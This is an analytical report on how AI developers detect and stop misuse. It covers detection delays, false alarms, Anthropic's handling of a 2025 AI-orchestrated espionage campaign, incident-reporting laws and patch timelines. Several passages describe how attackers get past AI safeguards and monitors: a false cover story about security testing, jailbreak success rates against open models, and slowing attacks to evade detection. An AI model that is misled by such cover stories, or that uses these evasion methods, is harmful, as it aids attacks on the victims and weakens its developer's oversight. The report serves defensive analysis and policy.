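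This first-order rule overestimates the delay here. *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2025) gives exact formulas for a simple signal that the detector watches continuously. The last column shows the delays from those formulas at 0.1 nats a day.

| Mean time between false alarms | Delay by the rule | Exact delay |
|---|---|---|
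| 100 days | 46 days | 17 days |
| 1,000 days | 69 days | 37 days |
| 10,000 days | 92 days | 59 days |

The rule overstates each delay by about a month but gets the differences nearly right. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds about three weeks to the delay. Better evidence helps more than a looser threshold, since doubling the information to 0.2 nats a day cuts the exact delay from 37 days to 22 with no extra false alarms.

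Attackers can weaken the evidence by working slowly. In the model that Ramtin and colleagues use, the information per day is proportional to the square of the attacker's pace. An attacker who slows to a fifth of the original pace goes undetected for an average of 270 days instead of 37 and does nearly 50% more total harm. Slowing down can also reverse the result of the timing test. An attack that takes 40 days at full speed lasts slightly longer than the average detection delay. At a fifth of the speed, it takes 200 days and finishes about 70 days before the average alarm.

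### One misuser among 100,000 accounts

A detector with one false alarm per 1,000 days on each account will produce 100 a day if a developer runs it on 100,000 accounts. Reducing this to one a day would increase the delay from 37 days to 82.

The same problem affects a one-time check. Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to a misuser, and the check wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent accounts. Even if it catches every misuser, it will flag about 100 innocent accounts for each misuser's account, so about 99% of its flags will be wrong.

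*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) works through a similar case, a small computer network with two intrusions a day among a million log entries. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms were real. Even with a detector that missed nothing, the false-alarm rate had to be 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of alarms to be real. Axelsson expected staff to learn to ignore the alarms, and noted old security lore that the best time to get past an ordinary alarm system is during the day, when the guards are used to false alarms.

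False alarms also delay the detection of real misuse. With ten million accounts and the same proportions, the check flags 10,000 innocent users and 100 misusers. If staff can review 500 cases a day, they need 20 days to finish, and the average misuser waits 10 days for a reviewer even though the software flagged the account at once.

Waiting for more evidence can get misusers reviewed sooner. A second, independent check that wrongly flags 1% of innocent users would leave 100 of them in the queue. Even if the check needs another week of activity, reviewers could then finish the queue within a day, so they would reach the average misuser after a little over seven days instead of ten. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses "waiting-time policies" of this general kind as an alternative to acting on every signal. Waiting doesn't help against harm that takes less than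 a week.

### Judging someone else's timing claim

Charniga and colleagues give epidemiologists a checklist for reporting delays. A similar checklist could help someone assess a claim that a company detects misuse "within two days."

- **Start and end.** Both times should run from the same event. Detection should end when a person able to act knows of the misuse, not when software logs it.
- **Response.** Ask how long it took to stop the misuse, including at weekends, and whether stopping it prevented the damage or only closed an account.
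- **Missing cases.** Ask how the company would know about attempts it failed to detect. Results from planted tests are better evidence than a list of successes.
- **Age of the data.** Three months after a release, no recorded case can have taken four months to detect.
- **Spread.** Ask for the number of cases, the fastest tenth of attacks and the slowest tenth of detections.
- **Dates.** Find out whether a date records the event itself, the first report of it or its entry into a database.
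- **False alarms.** A detection time means little without the false-alarm rate and the number of cases that staff can review in a day.
- **Adaptation.** Check whether the attackers in the data knew about the detector and had a reason to slow down.
- **Fragile numbers.** Double the least certain estimate and repeat the calculation. If the developer in the painting example needs 80 days instead of 40, its warning always comes too late, and hosting the model no longer protects any buyers.

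## What a developer can see and how fast it can act

A company that hosts a model receives every request its users make, so it can sometimes notice misuse before anyone else. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) compares a social media site, which usually discovers a propaganda campaign once the posts are circulating, with an AI developer, which may see the organizers choosing targets and drafting the posts. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, can no longer see the posts once they leave its service, so it relies on public reporting and other companies' data to learn what happened to them.

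GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (Isabella Duan, Zaheed Kara and colleagues, August 2026) surveys five current practices: filtering the training data, safety training, monitoring, access control, and testing before release. Developers apply monitoring and access control to a model in service. These two practices correspond roughly to the two parts of the defender's time, since monitoring affects how soon a developer learns of misuse and access control affects how soon the developer can stop it.

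### From one request to a network of accounts

The quickest check covers a single request. In the hypothetical system that Clymer and colleagues describe, one classifier (software trained to sort text into categories) examines each request before it reaches the model, and another examines the request together with the model's answer. Either one can immediately block the exchange and log it. Anthropic now uses similar real-time blocking on its most capable models to stop requests for help with ransomware or mass data theft, according to *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026).

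Such safeguards sometimes fail. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be just under 7%, so a safeguard could stop 93% of attempts and still let half of persistent attackers through by the tenth. But an attacker who succeeds on the tenth attempt has already failed nine times, and nine blocked requests from one account give the developer good reason to review the whole account.

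A developer reviews an account by judging its requests together. In the system that Clymer and colleagues describe, repeated suspicious requests lead to a temporary suspension, then a warning and then a ban. In the worst cases, a staff member reviews the record and reports the user to the authorities. Anthropic gives accounts involved in hacking a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds up points for the user's apparent threat, the model's contribution and the actual or possible damage. For the timing test, the user a developer most wants to find is one who has built working malware but has no known victim. Multiplying the points would give that user a score of zero, so Guru and colleagues chose to add them.

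Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. In 69% of them, the user had asked for help developing tools, mostly malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, had used the model to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network. Most of this misuse was preparation, which gives a developer some chance of acting before the damage occurs. But the sample contains only accounts that Anthropic caught and knew in some detail, so it cannot show how many attackers finished preparing unnoticed.

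The most dangerous accounts were also hard to pick out. The number of hacking techniques a user tried correlated only weakly (0.27) with the risk score. The group with the highest score had used 30 techniques, about as many as each of dozens of medium-risk users. It stood out because it had built software that let the model carry out one stage of an attack after another with little supervision.

Harm spread over many innocuous requests is harder to see than harm contained in a single request, so investigators look for connections between accounts, and between an account and content elsewhere on the internet. Anthropic traced about 70 supposedly independent news sites to a single account at a French advertising agency because the sites all ran on the same infrastructure.

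Stolen API keys make this work harder. Software usually reaches a hosted model with an API key, a code that identifies the paying customer, so a thief who uses someone else's key looks like that customer. Anthropic reports that one group of extortionists used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack more organizations. A lone activist ran a month-long hacking campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks using only stolen keys.

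Developers also see less when another company builds a product on their model, because they can see that company's account but the product's users are harder to identify. O'Brien and colleagues note that reaching those users may require identity checks and data-sharing agreements. The company that builds the product can do some of this work itself. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) lists classifiers and user monitoring among the measures relevant to firms building on others' models.

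Human investigators take over when software flags something it cannot explain. They work out who is behind an account, which other accounts belong to the same people and whether anyone has been harmed. This can take days, and a queue of false alarms slows it further.

Sometimes a developer's first warning comes from outside the company. A tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, led Anthropic to an account producing material for a radio station in the Central African Republic, which was broadcasting it every day. Outsiders usually notice misuse by its effects, so their tips tend to arrive after the harm has begun. Tips about weaknesses in the safeguards can come earlier, and Clymer and colleagues propose paying people to report such weaknesses.

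Clifford judges in *Preventing AI Misuse* that no available method is wholly reliable. Using several together helps most when they fail for different reasons. For example, a stolen key may defeat a customer identity check, but it does not make a request for ransomware look more innocent.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented case of a developer catching a serious attack. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state, which later received the highest risk score. The group used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude run commands and carry out long tasks, against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers told the model that they worked for legitimate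 security firms and were testing defences. The model then did 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| The attackers begin using Claude | Not disclosed |
| Anthropic notices the activity | Mid-September 2025 |
| Anthropic investigates, bans accounts as it finds them and notifies victims | The following ten days |
| Anthropic publishes its account | November 2025 |

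Outsiders cannot calculate the time to detection without a starting date. Anthropic says the attack was eventually detected because it was sustained, and that the attackers' cover story worked long enough for them to launch the campaign. It also describes work that continued over several days. Detection therefore probably took at least days and may have taken weeks.

The time to harm is easier to estimate. In one example, the model took one to four hours to scan a target, find a flaw, write an attack and get in, and a person reviewed its work for 2 to 10 minutes. In another, the model took two to six hours to copy a database and sort the contents, with 5 to 20 minutes of human review. Together these two stages take 3 to 10.5 hours. The attackers also had to collect passwords in between, and Anthropic gives no time for that.

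The attackers broke into a handful of the organizations, took account details and other private data, and created hidden accounts so they could return. Anthropic also found evidence that they handed lasting access to other teams. These victims were harmed before Anthropic responded. Banning the attackers could not recover the data or close the hidden accounts, so the victims needed Anthropic's warning to limit the remaining damage.

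Most of the targets escaped, but the bans may not be the reason in every case. Some organizations may have had good enough defences. The model was also unreliable and sometimes reported stolen passwords that did not work. Anthropic doesn't say how many intrusions its bans interrupted.

The ten days after detection matter as much as the missing date. Even at the slower pace, an attacker could complete the two timed stages more than 20 times in ten days. Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, so the attackers would have been losing access throughout. But when hacking is this fast, a developer's investigation mainly protects later victims. Even if Anthropic had noticed the first account within a minute, someone using a second account could have robbed a victim the same day.

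More recent attacks have been just as fast. In one 2026 case, extortionists went from a single stolen access code to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours, according to Anthropic. In another, they collected login tokens from more than 40 organizations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

The same developer can take months to act and still be early if the harm develops slowly, even though a response within hours was too late for a data theft. The French agency registered its news sites in mid-2025, and Anthropic removed its account no earlier than December of that year. The network eventually published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Anthropic still describes this as an early disruption because most of the articles had attracted hardly any readers.

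### From a blocked account to a withdrawn model

In July 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) found that these commitments left significant gaps in monitoring after release and in responding to incidents. O'Brien and colleagues had just tried to fill the gap in incident response with a range of "deployment corrections", from mild to severe. The last column of the table below applies the timing test to their list.

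| Correction | Examples | Effect on the timing test |
|---|---|---|
| User limits | Block a person or group, or admit only approved users | Stops those users until they find another way in |
| Rate limits | Cap the requests per hour, or the number of users or applications | Lengthens the time to harm |
| Feature limits | Filter answers, shorten the text the model can handle, or stop users retraining it | Makes some attacks slower or impossible |
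| Use bans | Prohibit high-stakes uses, or cut the model off from tools such as a web browser | A written ban works only if the developer can enforce it, but cutting off a tool works at once |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, cut its power or delete it | Ends all use on the developer's servers |

Unlike most measures, rate limits can help before anyone detects an attack. At its peak, the espionage campaign sent several requests per second. An attacker sending two per second makes 7,200 requests in an hour, which would take three days under a cap of 100 an hour. The cap has to cover all of an attacker's accounts combined, because someone with 20 separately capped accounts could finish in under four hours. Such a low cap would also be very inconvenient for ordinary customers who run long tasks.

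A company can withdraw a model quickly when it decides to. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days because it made things up. O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither had been available long enough for many other products to depend on it. They worry that companies will hesitate longer to withdraw models that customers have built into their businesses.

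Preparation can reduce that hesitation. The developer can list the customers whose services are critical to safety, so that it can keep the model running for them while cutting off everyone else. A false alarm then does less damage, so the developer can act on weaker evidence. It can also decide in advance which restrictions software should impose automatically and which need a person's judgment. O'Brien and colleagues favour automatic triggers where a failure would unfold quickly.

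According to Guru and colleagues, Anthropic currently relies mostly on the milder corrections. It bans accounts, blocks prohibited requests and uses a verification programme for security professionals to handle work that both attackers and defenders might do. It also shares technical signs of attacks with governments and other companies, and studies its most capable models under restricted access before a wider release. After the espionage campaign, it improved its classifiers and began working on ways to detect automated attacks earlier. It defended continuing to release such models by arguing that the abilities the attackers had exploited were also crucial for defence.

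### A month to correct a release

After stopping one group of attackers, a developer still has to decide whether to keep the model available on the same terms. Clymer and colleagues propose using a safety case for this decision, which is a structured argument that a system poses an acceptably low risk in a particular setting. Their example concerns large-scale harm by novices who use a hosted assistant.

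The developer estimates how likely novices are to succeed without the assistant, given how long the task takes and how long they are willing to keep trying. It repeats the estimate for novices using the assistant without safeguards, then for novices using it with safeguards, adding the time testers needed to get past them. Stronger safeguards make the task longer, so more people give up. The risk added by the release is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant.

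If that risk exceeds a chosen limit, the developer doesn't release the model. After a release, testers keep looking for new weaknesses in the places where misusers would look, including social media and black markets. The developer updates its estimate and has to act before the risk reaches the limit. If a correction takes m days, it must begin by the day on which

forecast risk m days ahead = limit

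For m, Clymer and colleagues use their placeholder of one month. The following calculation, which is not theirs, tests what happens if the month is wrong. Suppose the developer plans for 30 days and begins at the last permissible moment, and the risk doubles at a steady rate until the correction takes effect. The risk then peaks at

limit × 2^((actual days − 30) / doubling time in days)

| Actual time to correct | Peak if risk doubles every 30 days | Peak if risk doubles every 10 days |
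|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.6 times the limit | 0.2 times the limit |
| 30 days | At the limit | At the limit |
| 45 days | 1.4 times the limit | 2.8 times the limit |
| 60 days | Twice the limit | 8 times the limit |

A developer that plans for a correction to take a month loses little if it takes only a week, because it has restricted its customers just 23 days earlier than necessary. If the correction takes two months, the developer can badly overshoot the limit, especially if a method of misuse is spreading fast. It therefore makes sense to plan for the slowest correction that seems plausible, and to rehearse a correction to find out how long it takes.

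The month's starting point also matters. In the main argument, the month starts when the developer identifies a rising risk, but a footnote describes it as the time needed to notice the risk and reduce it. Suppose the risk doubles every 30 days, and the developer takes 20 days to notice it and another 30 to correct it. A developer that didn't count the 20 days would reach about 1.6 times its limit.

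Some failures give no warning. Somebody might publish a trick that defeats every safeguard at once, and the risk would rise suddenly rather than gradually. Clymer and colleagues allow for this by requiring the developer to estimate how much risk would emerge over the next month if its safeguards suddenly stopped working. The argument then depends on novices taking longer to cause harm than the developer takes to fix the safeguards. If the fix takes 30 days, a novice who needs only 20 can cause harm before it arrives.

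Even a novice who needs 60 days to cause harm may get all the help they want from the model early on. If that takes two days, a correction on day 30 comes four weeks too late. For a sudden failure, the developer should therefore compare its correction time with the time a misuser needs to get the model's help, which may be much shorter than the time to harm.

A month looks generous for acting on a recognized problem with a hosted model. In the same example, the developer updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours to fix known weaknesses, so a routine repair might take a day. Tay and Galactica suggest that a company can withdraw an entire model within days, and Anthropic spent ten days mapping the espionage campaign. These examples provide little evidence about how long a company may take to recognize a problem.

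### What the law requires, and by when

California and New York have set deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents to the government. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) has an effective date of January 1, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's law follows a year later. The deadlines below come from the California code, as published on the legal site Counsel Stack, and from the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026).

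| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that it happened, or after learning enough to reasonably believe so |
| Deadline if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly public summaries begin | January 2027 | January 2028 |

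Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but doesn't specify a number of days.

All of these duties begin once the developer knows something, so they don't limit the time to detection. New York's wording at least prevents a company from waiting until it is certain. The reports also go to officials, who then need time to act. An attacker who needs three hours to take over a company's systems could do so 24 times within New York's 72 hours and 120 times within California's 15 days. Anthropic's investigation of the espionage campaign took ten days, less than the 15 that California would have allowed for a first report.

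Most misuse would never reach these offices. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it requires developers to report only a "critical safety incident." For misuse, that generally means harm from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Much of the act's text follows California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026).

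The espionage campaign would probably not have qualified. Anthropic reported no deaths, and a handful of data thefts would rarely cause $1 billion in property damage, especially since the act excludes falls in share prices. The act's cyberattack provision also covers only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and people approved the main steps in this campaign.

New York's act lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three of them require that somebody has already suffered harm, and the other concerns a model that deceives its own developer. Suppose a company discovers that a customer is using its model to plan a mass killing, and nobody has been hurt yet. As written, the act doesn't seem to require a report, even under its 24-hour rule, although other laws might. A report could do the most good at this point, and a developer that relies on the legal minimum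 would miss the chance to make one. Its own plan should therefore say whom to call about an attack that hasn't happened yet.

The ordinary deadlines are more useful for correcting a release than for stopping an attack. If several companies report similar incidents, officials may notice a pattern that no single company could see. Officials may pass the reports on to other parts of government, but both states keep them out of public records. Other developers might have to wait for the yearly summary, which leaves out identifying details. If a company shares information with them directly, as Anthropic says it does, they are likely to get it much sooner.

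### What remains with open weights

O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their framework because its restrictions would be largely unenforceable on them. Özcan and colleagues recommend opening a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be effectively reduced.

Of the five practices in GovAI's survey, a developer can still apply the three that come before release, which are filtering the training data, training the model to refuse dangerous requests, and testing it. It can't monitor private copies or control access to them, but it can do both for any version it hosts. Other companies that host the model can also monitor their own customers, and a careless misuser may well choose such a service over buying hardware.

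The developer can also still receive tips from security firms, journalists and victims, and these become much more important. It can pass on warnings, help investigators recognize the model's output and use what it learns when it designs the next model. Laws that require it to report incidents still apply if its model is large enough, but it can report only the incidents it hears about.

The safety case changes the most. Clymer and colleagues write about hosted assistants, and their argument needs a developer that can make a correction. With open weights the developer can't make one, so the forecast risk has to stay below the limit for as long as people might use the model. If the risk from a published model doubled every year for five years, it would have to start at no more than 1/32 of the limit. The risk could also fall, for instance if banks or hospitals improved their defences, but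 the developer would be relying on other people for that.

Publishing one model can also give the developer of another less time to act. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company whose hosted model has been safe for six months. Then a competitor's model weights leak, and people use the leaked model to devise requests that get past the first company's filters. The company cannot repair the filters fast enough, and its model starts giving out dangerous biological information. It withdraws the model from everyone, including trusted customers, because attackers might take over their accounts. It then obtains a copy of the leaked model, uses it to train better filters and eventually restores the service.

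## Hacking and the time left to patch

Hacking has better records of timing than most crimes because security companies have spent years measuring how fast attackers strike and how fast their targets respond. Many attacks begin with a flaw, a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something the program should prevent, such as reading private files or taking over the machine. Code that takes advantage of a flaw is called an exploit. AI models can now find flaws, write exploits and help repair the faulty code, so they affect how fast both attackers and defenders work.

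### The life of a flaw

In the usual sequence, a researcher finds a flaw and reports it privately to the vendor, meaning the company or volunteer group that maintains the software. The vendor writes a patch, which replaces the faulty code, and releases it. The researcher then publishes the technical details. Customers install the patch, some within hours and others months later or never.

An attacker can exploit the flaw at any point in this sequence, even before the researcher finds it. Security professionals call a flaw a "zero-day" if attackers use it before a patch exists, because the vendor has had no days to fix it. In 2025 at least two groups exploited a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents at work, before Microsoft had a patch. Three more groups exploited it after the patches came out in late July, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off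 access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The later victims had presumably not installed the patches.

Releasing a patch also reveals the flaw it fixes. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program, see which lines changed and work out what was wrong. If only the new version checks the length of a password, for example, the attacker knows to try a very long one on anyone still running the old version. This work used to take skill and time, but language models have made it much faster. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026), writing for Google's flaw-finding team Project Zero, considers zero a reasonable though imperfect estimate of the time attackers need to turn a patch into an exploit.

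Some patches have to pass through another company before they reach users. For example, a chip maker may send a fix to phone makers, which then have to build it into their own updates. Willis (2025), who leads Project Zero, points out that users are safe only once they have installed the final update. Meanwhile, an attacker may be able to study the chip maker's fix.

### From ninety days to thirty

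Publishing a software flaw immediately gives attackers the details before customers have a patch, but promising to keep it secret forever gives the vendor little reason to hurry, since customers suffer most of the damage. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models this problem mathematically. In the model, a vendor left to itself typically releases the patch later than would be best for society, and a disclosure deadline makes the vendor work faster. The best policy therefore usually gives the vendor a limited period of secrecy. The model also shows that a longer period doesn't always produce a better patch.

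Ninety days became a common compromise. From 2021, Google's Project Zero gave vendors 90 days to release a patch. If they met the deadline, it published the details 30 days after the patch, to give customers time to install it. In July 2025 it also began announcing, within about a week of each report, which product had a flaw and when the deadline would expire. According to the news site The Record, this was meant to alert other companies that would need to pass on the fix. Schneier (2025) had mixed feelings about the change, which he discussed in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*.

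In November 2026, Project Zero and Anthropic announced much shorter deadlines, three days apart. Anthropic set out the terms of its policy in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026).

| | Old deadline | New deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | 90 days, with details published 30 days after a timely patch | 90 days in all cases, falling to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028 |
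| Anthropic, serious flaws | 90 days | 30 days from January 2027 |
| Anthropic, other flaws | 90 days | 45 days from January 2027 |
| Anthropic, flaws already under attack | 7 days | 7 days |

Both organizations' main reason is that someone else is now more likely to find the same flaw while the vendor is still working on it. Suppose that each day the flaw stays secret, there is a small, fixed chance that an attacker finds it independently. The table shows the chance that this happens before the patch is ready.

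| Days until the patch | If the daily chance is 0.1% | If the daily chance is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 26% | 95% |
| 90 | 9% | 60% |
| 60 | 6% | 45% |
| 30 | 3% | 26% |

The daily chances are invented, but they show why a sensible deadline can become a bad one. At 0.1% a day, cutting the period from 90 days to 30 reduces the risk by about 6 percentage points, which may not justify the trouble. At 1% a day, the same cut reduces the risk by 33 points, and 30 days of secrecy are as dangerous as 300 days at 0.1%.

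The two organizations disagree about withholding technical details after the patch is out. Anthropic will wait 30 days before it shares full details, down from 45. Silvanovich argues that such a wait no longer gives much protection, because attackers can get the details from the patch, and that it can give users a false sense of secrecy. Her argument is convincing when attackers have a capable model. The delay may still hinder attackers who don't have one, though their number is shrinking.

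Project Zero's new rule has the side effect of giving vendors that patch quickly more secrecy than before, until the deadline is shortened. For a bug patched on day 20, the details went online on day 50 under the old rule but stay private until day 90 under the new one. A vendor that needs 50 days to patch will be worse off in 2028, when the details will come out 20 days before its patch.

Vendors raised this danger when Project Zero consulted them, which is why the deadline will shorten in stages. They also warned that a strict deadline could lead them to fix Project Zero's discoveries before more serious flaws reported by others, and that some vendors might stop trying if they could never meet it. Some systems are slow to fix, so Anthropic will agree on separate schedules for flaws in critical infrastructure and in technical standards that many products share.

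### How fast attackers strike and customers patch

Three widely quoted figures describe the race between exploits and patches, and each measures something different.

| What the figure measures | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Average time from a patch to the first known attack | 63 days in 2018 | About −7 days in 2025 |
| Median time from a severe flaw's publication to its entry in the US catalogue of exploited flaws | 8.5 days in 2024 | 5 days in 2025 |
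| Median time to patch a flaw completely | 32 days in the 2025 edition | 43 days in the 2026 edition |

The negative figure comes from Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, and means that attacks on a flaw began, on average, a week before the patch. An average can't establish the conclusion Kutscher (2026) draws in *M-Trends 2026*, that attackers now routinely strike before a patch exists. If attackers exploit one flaw 30 days before its patch and two others 4 and 5 days after theirs, the average is −7 days even though two of the three patches came first. The trend does show that defenders can no longer count on having weeks to patch.

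The second row comes from Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026). CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, adds a flaw to its catalogue once it has evidence of an attack. The first attack therefore comes before the listing, so attackers are often faster than the five-day median suggests. The mean was 28.5 days.

These two figures cover only flaws that somebody attacked. Rapid7 counted 146 newly disclosed severe flaws with confirmed attacks in 2025, twice as many as the year before but only 0.8% of those disclosed. A company that leaves a randomly chosen flaw unpatched for five days will therefore usually not be attacked through that flaw, but the company doesn't know in advance which flaws attackers will choose.

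The patching figure is from Verizon's annual study of data breaches. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) quotes the study's median of 43 days and reports that organizations had completely fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue, down from 38% a year earlier. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, gives a median of 9 days, although his company, Qualys, supplied data for the same study. The medians probably differ because Verizon measures the time until an organization has fixed every affected machine, while Qualys counts each machine separately. A company with 100 computers might patch most of them in the first week and the last one on day 43. The longer figure matters more for security because an attacker can get in through a single unpatched machine.

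Abbasi's data also suggest that patching slowed because the workload grew. Defenders fixed more than ever in 2025, but the number of cases to fix, counting each flaw on each machine, rose from 296 million to 527 million in a year. Four weeks after CISA listed a flaw, 35% of cases were still open, up from 27% in 2024. Abbasi argues that staff who have to assess, schedule and approve each change cannot go much faster, and recommends automation. Although Qualys sells such tools, the backlog is real.

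Adding the vendor's time to release a patch to the customer's time to install it gives a rough estimate of how long a flaw stays useful to attackers. If a vendor takes the full 90 days and a typical customer then needs 43, the total is 133 days. A 30-day deadline reduces it to 73 days, more than half of which is installation. Shorter deadlines for vendors will therefore achieve less and less unless customers speed up too.

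### After the break-in

Patching prevents only some break-ins. Software flaws accounted for 32% of the break-ins whose cause Mandiant could identify in 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) reports that in Rapid7's investigations they accounted for 25%, while 44% began with a valid account that lacked a second login check. A stolen password works even on a fully patched system, so the victim has to detect the intruder inside the network.

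Security companies call the time an intruder spends in a victim's network before detection the "dwell time". The median was 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). It was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans who used false identities to get IT jobs at foreign companies. Victims who found the intruder themselves took about nine days, while those who learned from an outsider took 25.

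Criminal groups often divide the work. One breaks in, perhaps with a fake browser update, and passes its access to another that specializes in extortion. The median time for this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. Mandiant saw such partnerships in 9% of its investigations, so the 22-second median doesn't apply to hacking in general.

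They also don't measure the time to harm. In one case that Mandiant investigated, the second group began working inside the network about 70 minutes after the first infection, and only later destroyed the backups and deployed ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Somebody who responded to the first alert within an hour could have had only one computer to clean. But that alert would have looked like routine malware, and it might have arrived at night or on a weekend.

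Most of the damage from ransomware comes at once, when the attackers lock the files. In 44% of ransomware cases, the victim learned of the break-in from the attackers, usually too late to prevent the damage. Dwell time is therefore a misleading measure of progress. If attackers lock the files and announce themselves after three days instead of ten, the recorded dwell time falls by a week, even though the defenders have become no better at detection.

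A spy, by contrast, usually wants to stay hidden and keep reading. Suppose a spy copies the same amount of a company's email every day and would normally go undetected for 122 days. If the company discovers the spy on day 14, it prevents 89% of the theft. If ransomware locks the company's files on day 3, discovering the attack on day 14 doesn't prevent any of the locking.

Some espionage is faster. The spies who used Claude could copy a database within hours, and a thief who takes the most valuable file first loses little if discovered later. Other intrusions last longer than the victim keeps its logs. Those involving Brickstorm, a hidden program that gives spies continued access, lasted an average of 393 days. A victim that keeps its logs for the usual 90 days would have records of only the last quarter of such an intrusion, and might never learn what the spies took.

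Ransomware victims can also reduce their losses by keeping copies of their data that nobody on the main network can change or delete. Attackers know this and now look for backups to destroy. A protected backup turns a possibly ruinous loss into an expensive interruption, but it doesn't speed up detection or stop criminals from publishing stolen files.

### What AI has changed

The clearest change is that defenders are finding more flaws. Silvanovich reports that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in software where it once found a few a year. Mandiant's AI system found more than 100 critical flaws in two days during one investigation, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on flaw disclosure. Organizations with early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found more than 10,000.

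Finding a flaw helps only if somebody fixes it. AI can help write patches faster, but vendors still have to test them and customers still have to install them. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the abstract of an article by Melissa Hathaway, who faults software companies for putting quick releases ahead of secure design for decades. Old flaws are now coming to light faster than the industry can fix them.

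Anthropic has observed that different models increasingly find the same flaws. This makes it less safe to rely on secrecy, but it also makes patching more useful, because a flaw that one model has found is one that an attacker's model would probably have found too. If every model found different flaws, defenders could patch thousands and hardly affect the attackers.

The evidence on how much AI has helped attackers is harder to interpret. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that AI has cut the time attackers need to exploit known flaws from months to hours. But its data end in October 2025, before the most capable hacking models appeared, and Help Net Security points out that the growth in attacks through flaws came before the surge in AI-assisted discovery. Mandiant doesn't consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused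 breaches, and its figure for time to exploit had already fallen from 63 days to −1 by 2024. AI therefore can't explain most of the speed-up in the published figures, which provide little evidence about the models of 2026.

Tests show that open models have quickly gained the ability to hack. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026 by the Chinese developer Z.ai, performed about as well on narrow hacking tasks as a closed model from four months earlier. Its successor, GLM-5.3, can build complete exploits without human help. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques all failed against Anthropic's protected models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai,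 but they acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders.

*GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. At that 12% success rate, 20 attempts would produce at least one exploit 93% of the time, if attempts were independent. If someone ran a private copy of the model, nobody else would see the failed attempts.

Blanco also reports a counterargument from the AI researcher Nathan Lambert. By October 6, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, and Lambert concluded that the case for banning open models was weaker than its supporters claimed. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against an immediate wave of destructive hacking, which victims would have noticed. It is much weaker evidence about espionage, since a month is a quarter of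 the median dwell time for spies. Victims may also be unable to tell which model the attackers used, if any.

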